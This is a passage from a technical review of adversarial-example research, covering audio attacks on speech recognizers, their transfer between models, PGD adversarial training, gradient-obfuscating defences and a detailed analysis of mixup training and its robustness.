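The speech model resembled DeepSpeech 2, a recognizer that turns audio directly into text. It had a word error rate of 12% on clean recordings. Cisse and colleagues attacked all 2,620 clean test segments of LibriSpeech, a collection of read English speech, once using the CTC loss and once using Houdini. The table shows the word and character error rates, as percentages, for four limits on the distortion.

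| Cap $\epsilon$ | Words, CTC | Words, Houdini | Characters, CTC | Characters, Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 46.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 29.8 | 66.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 0.2 | 51 | 85.4 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 68 | 96.1 | 9.3 | 12 |

At the smallest distortion, Houdini caused 2.3 times as many word errors as the attack on the training loss. However, the word and character error rates are hard to reconcile. A hundred characters of English contain roughly 20 words, so 12 character errors would normally affect at most 12 words, giving a word error rate of 60% rather than the reported 96.1%. A missing or extra space can affect two words at once, but such errors would have to make up a large share of the total to explain the gap. The comparison between the two attacks may still hold, since both were measured the same way.

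To test whether people could hear the difference, Cisse and colleagues played about 100 listeners an original clip and its altered version, then a repeat of one of them, and asked which it was. Listeners were right 53.73% of the time; guessing would give 50%. The researchers called this statistically indistinguishable from chance, but at least nine people judged each of 100 clips. If those 900 or more judgements were independent, chance would produce a result this far from 50% only about once in 40 experiments, so listeners may have heard a slight difference. The same figure appears in a comparison with the probit loss at the smallest cap, so it is weak evidence about the louder distortions in the table. In that comparison, listeners recognized every probit example, apparently because the method added something like white noise.

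Targeted attacks on speech worked only when the target phrase sounded similar to the original. When the target was very different, the model's transcript was wrong but not close to the target.

Cisse and colleagues also tried a black-box attack by playing clips to an Android phone running Google Voice. It transcribed the altered clip of "Her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted", but made only small mistakes on the unaltered clip. They concluded that adversarial examples for speech transfer between models, as they do for images. But two printed examples and no error rate are too little evidence for a general claim.

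### Targeted audio and the question of transfer

Six months later, targeted speech attacks no longer required the target phrase to sound like the original. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech using 100 recordings, with ten randomly chosen target phrases for each. Every attack produced a transcript that matched its target exactly. The distortion was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between a quiet room and a person talking. Carlini and Wagner could also make the system transcribe music as speech, and they found it easier to hide speech from the system than to make it transcribe a different phrase.

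These results used the CTC loss, the surrogate that Houdini had outperformed. A loss designed for the attack made the distortion even quieter, at 38 decibels below the recording, but guaranteed success only against a simpler method of decoding the transcript. A surrogate that works poorly in a weak attack can therefore be good enough for a long optimization, although the two studies used different models and goals, so their losses can't be compared directly. One-step attacks could still cause random errors, but they failed to produce chosen phrases because the loss soon stopped improving along the FGSM direction.

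Carlini and Wagner needed full access to the model for their attack, and their examples stopped working when a loudspeaker played them to a microphone. They left open whether the examples would also fool other systems.

In the first large test of transfer, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) found in *SoK* that audio from gradient-based attacks almost never fooled a second model, even one with the same design, data, settings and random seed. They attributed this to small random differences in how graphics processors carry out the training. They suspected that attacks could still transfer to a model fine-tuned (trained further) from the one under attack. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputed the general finding and reported that gradient-based audio attacks can transfer.

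Targeted attacks do transfer between some newer models, which first learn from large amounts of unlabelled audio in a stage called self-supervised pretraining. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, made 85 targeted examples on two such models and tried them on twelve others. At the word level, the examples achieved 50% to 81% of the target on six models that had learned from similar audio, about 20% on two pretrained on other data, and under 8% on four without this kind of pretraining. They also compared versions of one model with and without the pretraining, and targeted attacks transferred well only between versions that had it.

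Transfer still depends heavily on the type of model. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, raised the word error rate of HuBERT, a self-supervised speech recognizer, from 2% to as much as 19% with perturbations made for the related model Wav2Vec 2.0. The same approach hardly affected OpenAI's Whisper, which has a different architecture and was trained on labelled audio. Attacks made for Whisper mostly transfer poorly in the other direction too, according to *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026). Google Voice may well have misheard the 2017 clips, but these results give little reason to expect that any given system would.

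### Iterative attacks become the test

While work on Houdini was under way, researchers were also rethinking what counts as evidence for a defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, published in June, wrote the goal of a robust network as one optimization problem inside another:

$$\min_{W}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,W)\Big].$$

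The inner maximization of the training loss $L$ is the attack, and the outer minimization over the weights is adversarial training. FGSM solves the inner problem crudely, in a single step. Mądry and colleagues used an iterative attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), and started it from random points.

The inner problem has many local maxima, so a search could miss the worst one. To see how likely this was, they ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but the losses there were very similar, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients. The evidence is experimental and does not certify robustness, and they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

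Networks trained on PGD examples kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest white-box attacks tried. They kept more than 95% and 64% against black-box attacks. Large networks were essential, as Kurakin and colleagues had suspected.

A network can resist a one-step attack and still fail against an iterative one. Suppose the loss along the FGSM direction starts at 0.1, climbs to 3 after 40% of the permitted distance, and falls back to 0.2 at the end. FGSM moves the whole distance in one step and reaches a loss of 0.2, so the network looks robust. An iterative attack climbs to the peak and stays near it. Training on FGSM examples can produce this shape because it penalizes a high loss only at the point FGSM reaches.

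### Defences that hide the gradient

Iterative attacks also need a useful gradient, and many new defences made it unusable without removing the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Some used operations with no derivative, some added randomness that made any single gradient misleading, and some ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

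Cissé co-developed one of the broken defences. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) altered each image before classifying it, for instance by compressing it, storing its colours less precisely or rebuilding it from small patches. They reported that their best version stopped 60% of strong gray-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge of the system, and 90% of strong black-box attacks. They credited this to the transformations being random and non-differentiable.

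Both properties hide the gradient. Rounding a pixel value, for example, removes most tiny changes, so the computed gradient is zero even though a slightly larger change would alter the rounded value. But the transformed image stays close to the original, so an attacker can estimate the gradient as if the transformation had changed nothing, and average over the randomness. Athalye and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy on ImageNet to 0%. They tested the transformations alone, without adversarial training, against an attacker who knows the defence. The result refutes the idea that the transformations are hard to get around, but not the original black-box figure.

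The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Athalye and colleagues attacked it with changes of up to about eight brightness steps per pixel. They found no sign of hidden gradients.

They also listed five warning signs that an attack is not working properly: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based search misses, larger perturbations do not succeed more often, and unlimited perturbations do not always succeed. Researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that some defences hide their gradients without displaying these signs.

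### Testing against attackers who know the defence

Current tests combine several strong attacks, and careful ones add an attack designed for the specific defence. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, is a common choice for image classifiers. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, ran it on CIFAR-10 models with 100 iterations and five restarts, a far more thorough search than the single-step attack used to test Parseval networks.

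In speech recognition, *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studied the exception that Abdullah and colleagues had suspected. Many organizations fine-tune a public model and keep the result private. Perturbations made using only the public model raised the private models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%, across four models and three languages. Training the private model on examples made against the public one, while penalizing how far they shift its internal representations, gave strong protection against this attack but little against an attacker who knew this training method and used it to train a substitute model.

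Nafez and colleagues therefore added training examples made with the gradients of both the public and the private model. This helped considerably against the informed attacker but weakened protection somewhat against the simpler attack. The complete defence reduced the average error under the simpler attack to 27.8%, still more than 11 percentage points above the rate on clean speech.

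## mixup, October 2017, and its later use and theory

Adversarial training is slow because it has to generate new attacks on the training examples as the network changes. In October 2017 Zhang and colleagues proposed mixup, which also trains on altered inputs but makes them by blending pairs of ordinary examples rather than by attacking the network. It takes a few lines of code and adds almost no computation. They mainly aimed to improve accuracy on new data, and presented robustness as one of several benefits.

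### Training on neighbourhoods instead of points

Classical theory guarantees that empirical risk minimization (ERM) converges as the amount of data grows, provided the model doesn't grow with it. In practice, designers build larger networks when they have more data. Zhang and colleagues blamed ERM for two failures of such networks. The networks can memorize a training set even if its labels are random, and their predictions change sharply on inputs just outside it, as adversarial examples show.

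Vicinal risk minimization, which Olivier Chapelle and colleagues introduced in 2000, replaces each training point with a distribution over nearby points. Training minimizes the average loss on virtual examples drawn from these distributions, as empirical risk minimization (ERM) does on the real examples.

The designer has to choose the shape of the cloud around each training example. A Gaussian cloud adds random noise to each input. For photographs, designers usually add mirror images and slightly rotated or rescaled copies. This takes knowledge of the data, because mirroring a photograph of a cat doesn't change its label, but mirroring a "b" turns it into a "d". It also assumes that every point in the cloud has the original's label, so training includes no examples between two classes.

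### Blending pairs of examples

mixup draws two training examples at random and blends both their inputs and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Here a label is a list of shares, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose $\lambda = 0.7$, the first image shows a cat and the second a dog. The blend is a double exposure with the label 70% cat and 30% dog. If the network gives "cat" a probability $p$ and "dog" the rest, the usual log-loss is

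$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p).$$

The loss on such a blend can never reach zero, and here its minimum is 0.61, at $p = 0.7$. A network that is 99% sure of the cat has a loss of 1.39, so overconfidence increases the loss.

The ideal prediction therefore changes in a straight line as the blend shifts from cat to dog. Mixup spreads this change between classes over the whole distance between two images. This differs from the linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples, in which steep slopes add up over many inputs. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that a network trained with mixup had smaller gradients between training images than one trained with ERM.

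The share $\lambda$ comes from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the images blend. At $\alpha = 1$, every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. At 0.2, a setting used for ImageNet, one image makes up more than 90% of the blend in about two thirds of draws. El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) note in *Mixup Regularization* that mixup becomes ERM as $\alpha$ approaches 0, because $\lambda$ is then always 0 or 1, and that every blend becomes half and half as $\alpha$ grows without limit.

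### Accuracy and memorized labels

The table gives test or validation error in per cent. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Data | Network | ERM | mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 90 epochs | ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 23.3 |
| ImageNet, 200 epochs | ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 22.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 epochs | ResNet-101 | 22.0 | 20.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual network | 3.8 | 2.7 |
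| CIFAR-100 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 25.6 | 21.1 |
| Spoken commands | VGG-11 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Spoken commands | LeNet | 10.3 | 11.3 |

On ImageNet, mixup helped more when training ran longer. It improved ResNet-50's accuracy over ERM by only 0.2 points with 90 epochs of training but by 1.5 points with 200, while ERM itself did not improve with longer training. Zhang and colleagues also found that larger networks tended to benefit more from mixup.

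With mixup, the error of the smaller speech network, LeNet, rose to 10.8% at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 11.3% at $\alpha = 0.2$, although the paper's text claims that mixup outperforms ERM on this task. LeNet probably struggled to fit the real recordings and had little capacity left for the blended ones. Even on ImageNet, a large $\alpha$ led to underfitting.

The most dramatic result came when Zhang and colleagues replaced 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. The network trained with ERM had a final test error of 73.9% and had memorized more than 99% of the corrupted labels. With mixup, the final test error was 30.9%, and the network reproduced only about 15% of the corrupted labels. This run used $\alpha = 32$, which makes almost every blend close to half and half. To memorize a wrong label, the network would have to fit that image's blends with thousands of partners.

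Much of this gap opened late in training. The two networks' lowest errors during training were 36.5% and 25.3%, so stopping ERM at the right moment would have closed most of the gap. Dropout, the leading remedy at the time, finished at 35.1%, and dropout combined with mixup finished at 24.8%.

### Which parts of the method matter

Zhang and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time on CIFAR-10 to find out where the benefit comes from. They ran each version with two strengths of weight decay, and the table shows the better of the two results.

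| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
| ERM | 5.18% |
| mixup | 4.24% |
| Blend inputs and labels, but only with near neighbours | 4.98% |
| Blend inputs only, across all classes | 5.17% |
| Blend inputs only, within one class | 5.23% |
| Soften all labels by a fixed amount | 5.02% |
| Blend inputs and soften labels by a fixed amount | 4.98% |
| Add Gaussian noise to inputs | 5.04% |

Blending the images but keeping the dominant image's label barely helped. Softening the labels by a fixed amount helped a little, with or without blended images. The gain was large only when the labels were mixed in the same proportions as the images and each image's partner could come from anywhere in the dataset. Mixup's lead over the other versions is much larger than the differences among them, which are small enough to be chance.

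### mixup under attack

Zhang and colleagues tested robustness with ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet, allowing changes of up to 4 brightness levels per pixel value. They made the black-box adversarial examples using a separate ERM network. The figures are top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's top prediction was wrong.

| Attack | ERM | mixup |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, one step | 90.7% | 75.2% |
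| White-box, ten steps | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Black-box, one step | 57.0% | 46.0% |
| Black-box, ten steps | 57.3% | 40.9% |

The paper describes the network as 2.7 times more robust in the first row, which is the ratio of the two accuracies, 24.8% and 9.3%. The error rate fell by about a sixth.

Mixup's advantage disappeared under a ten-step attack. Its top-5 error, the share of images whose true class is not among the network's five best guesses, was 95.8%, compared with 93.4% for ERM. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that neither network withstood this attack, yet they claimed in the abstract, without qualification, that mixup increases robustness to adversarial examples.

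Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019) confirmed the weakness on CIFAR-10 in *Mixup Inference*. A mixup network's accuracy fell from 93.8% on clean images to 3.1% under a 200-step attack that could change each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels.

The black-box gains are larger but hard to interpret. The adversarial examples were made on a network trained with ERM, so the mixup network may have resisted them partly because it differed from that network. A fairer comparison would also have used examples made on a second mixup network.

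Pang and colleagues tried to make mixup more effective by blending each test image with random clean images and averaging the predictions. Blending shrinks any perturbation along with the test image. Accuracy under the 200-step attack rose to as much as 30.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 11 points, but the attacker in this test didn't know about the blending. They also reported some benefit against an attacker who did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) explains that such claims are difficult to check because testers have to average an attack's success over many random draws.

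### Why blending works, and when it misleads

Blending an image with another is the same as moving it part of the way towards that image:

$$\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j = x_i + (1-\lambda)(x_j - x_i).$$

In *How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?* (2020), Zhang, Deng and colleagues, a different group, used this to expand the mixup loss around the real training examples. To second order, the mixup loss equals the ordinary loss plus three terms that depend on how the network's output slopes and curves in the directions of other training examples. mixup thus acts as a regularizer that adapts to the data. Cissé co-authored a parallel analysis, led by Luigi Carratino, that produced more complicated terms.

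For logistic regression, a linear classifier, Zhang, Deng and colleagues connected these terms to attacks. They proved that if the model classifies its training data correctly, the approximated mixup loss is an upper bound on the approximated adversarial loss. Lowering the first therefore lowers a ceiling on the second. The bound covers perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to

$$\min_i |\cos(\theta, x_i)|\;\cdot\;\min_i\|x_i\|_2\;\cdot\;\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+1},$$

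where $\theta$ is the vector of weights. The last factor is 1/3 at $\alpha = 1$, 1/7 at $\alpha = 0.2$, and 0 in the limit where mixup becomes ERM. The first factor is the weak point, since a single image at nearly a right angle to the weights shrinks the protected length almost to nothing. In their experiments this factor tended to grow during training. They also extended the result to ReLU networks.

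This theory fits the one-step results better than the ten-step ones. It describes the loss only close to each image, so it does not account for the curvature farther away that an iterative attack on a deep network can follow. Zhang, Deng and colleagues claimed protection only against small attacks, which they associated with single steps.

In one simple setting mixup changes nothing. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, studied linear models with a constant term and squared error. There, the average mixup loss is

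$$R_{\text{mixup}} = (1-2c)\,R_{\text{ERM}} + 2c\,(\bar{y} - w^\top\bar{x})^2,$$

where $c$ is the average of $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average input and label. The ERM solution already makes the last term zero, so both methods choose the same weights $w$. The equivalence can fail with the logistic loss or with a model that squares its input.

Mixup can make a model misclassify its own training data. Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training*, placed three points on a line at 0, 1 and 2, with the outer two in class A and the middle one in class B. Suppose every blend is half and half. Of the nine equally likely ordered pairs, three land on the middle point. Two of these blend the outer points and are labeled A, and the third blends the middle point with itself and is labeled B. The best prediction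 there is therefore two thirds A, although the point belongs to B. A small network came close to this at $\alpha = 128$, giving A a probability of 0.65. At $\alpha = 1$ it gave A a probability of 0.16 and classified the point correctly.

The problem disappears if no training point lies on a line between another point and a point of a different class. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that the ideal mixup classifier then labels every training point correctly. Real images seem to meet this condition well enough, since training accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 stayed within 1% of ERM's even at $\alpha = 1{,}024$.

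Training with mixup for too long can also reduce test accuracy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs without crops or flips. With mixup, test accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs, while ERM showed no such decline. They attribute the decline to wrong labels, since a mixture of two animals may look more like a third, or its true class may not change in proportion to the blend. Networks tend to learn the clean pattern first and fit the noise from these labels later. They derived this sequence mathematically for a regression model, so for classification it remains an analogy supported by experiments. The decline may have gone unnoticed earlier because the 2017 CIFAR runs stopped at 200 epochs and because random crops and flips delay it.

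### Adding mixup to adversarial training

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that early stopping worked better than mixup in adversarial training, although mixup's ability to counter memorization had made it seem well suited to the task. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues, the error under attack fell to 43.2%, then rose to 51.4% as training continued, which they called robust overfitting. On a ResNet-18, the error was 49.1% at the end of training with mixup and 46.9% with early stopping alone. Weak blending did not prevent the overfitting, and strong blending held back learning.

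Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, got a small gain from mixup by also averaging the network's weights over recent training steps. Averaging works best when successive versions of the network are equally good but make different mistakes, and mixup stops the later versions from deteriorating. Against a strong combination of attacks, ordinary crops with weight averaging reached 54.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Using mixup added 0.9 points, while CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, added 3.1.

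mixup worked best here at $\alpha = 0.2$, with blends close to the original images. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that blending destroys fine local detail that robust networks need, whereas a pasted patch keeps it intact. The order of operations may matter as well. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) reports more robustness from applying such methods to clean images than to adversarial examples, but lower accuracy on clean images.

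A related method, interpolated adversarial training, applies mixup to both clean and adversarial examples. In tests by Pang and colleagues, it reached 89.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 42.5% under the 200-step attack. They gave no figures for adversarial training alone, so their results cannot show how much mixup contributed.

### Relatives and later use

Yuji Tokozume and colleagues developed between-class learning, a method very similar to mixup, for sound recognition and then for images. According to *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), it differs from mixup mainly in drawing the blending share from a uniform distribution.

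Two influential variants followed in 2019. Manifold mixup blends the outputs of a hidden layer instead of the images. Zhang and colleagues had tried this in their ablations. Blending at the first of five positions inside the network gave an error of 4.44%, slightly worse than blending the images, and blending deeper was worse still. CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another and weights the labels by area. For a dog to make up 30% of the example, the patch from the dog image covers 55% of the width and 55% of the height.

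Other variants try to avoid misleading blends. AdaMixup learns which mixing proportions avoid them, and Local Mixup gives less weight to blends of distant images. El-Laham and colleagues blend the predictions for two examples instead of the inputs, which for classification means blending the network's class scores. The 2017 paper called the extension to image segmentation "less obvious", but Jin and colleagues cover mixup's use in segmentation, object detection, text, graphs and speech, and in training with few or no labels.

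By 2026, mixup was a standard method in comparisons of robust training. Hanselle and colleagues tuned each method on clean images, then tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images degraded by noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion. mixup lowered the error from 25.1% to 23.0%, while training on worst-case perturbations lowered it to 19.5%. However, the model trained with mixup predicted probabilities that matched its accuracy better than those of any other single method. They also trained models to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, training on judgements of helpfulness and testing on judgements of harmlessness. mixup cut the error on this task from 49.0% to 46.1%, and Gaussian noise cut it to 38.8%.
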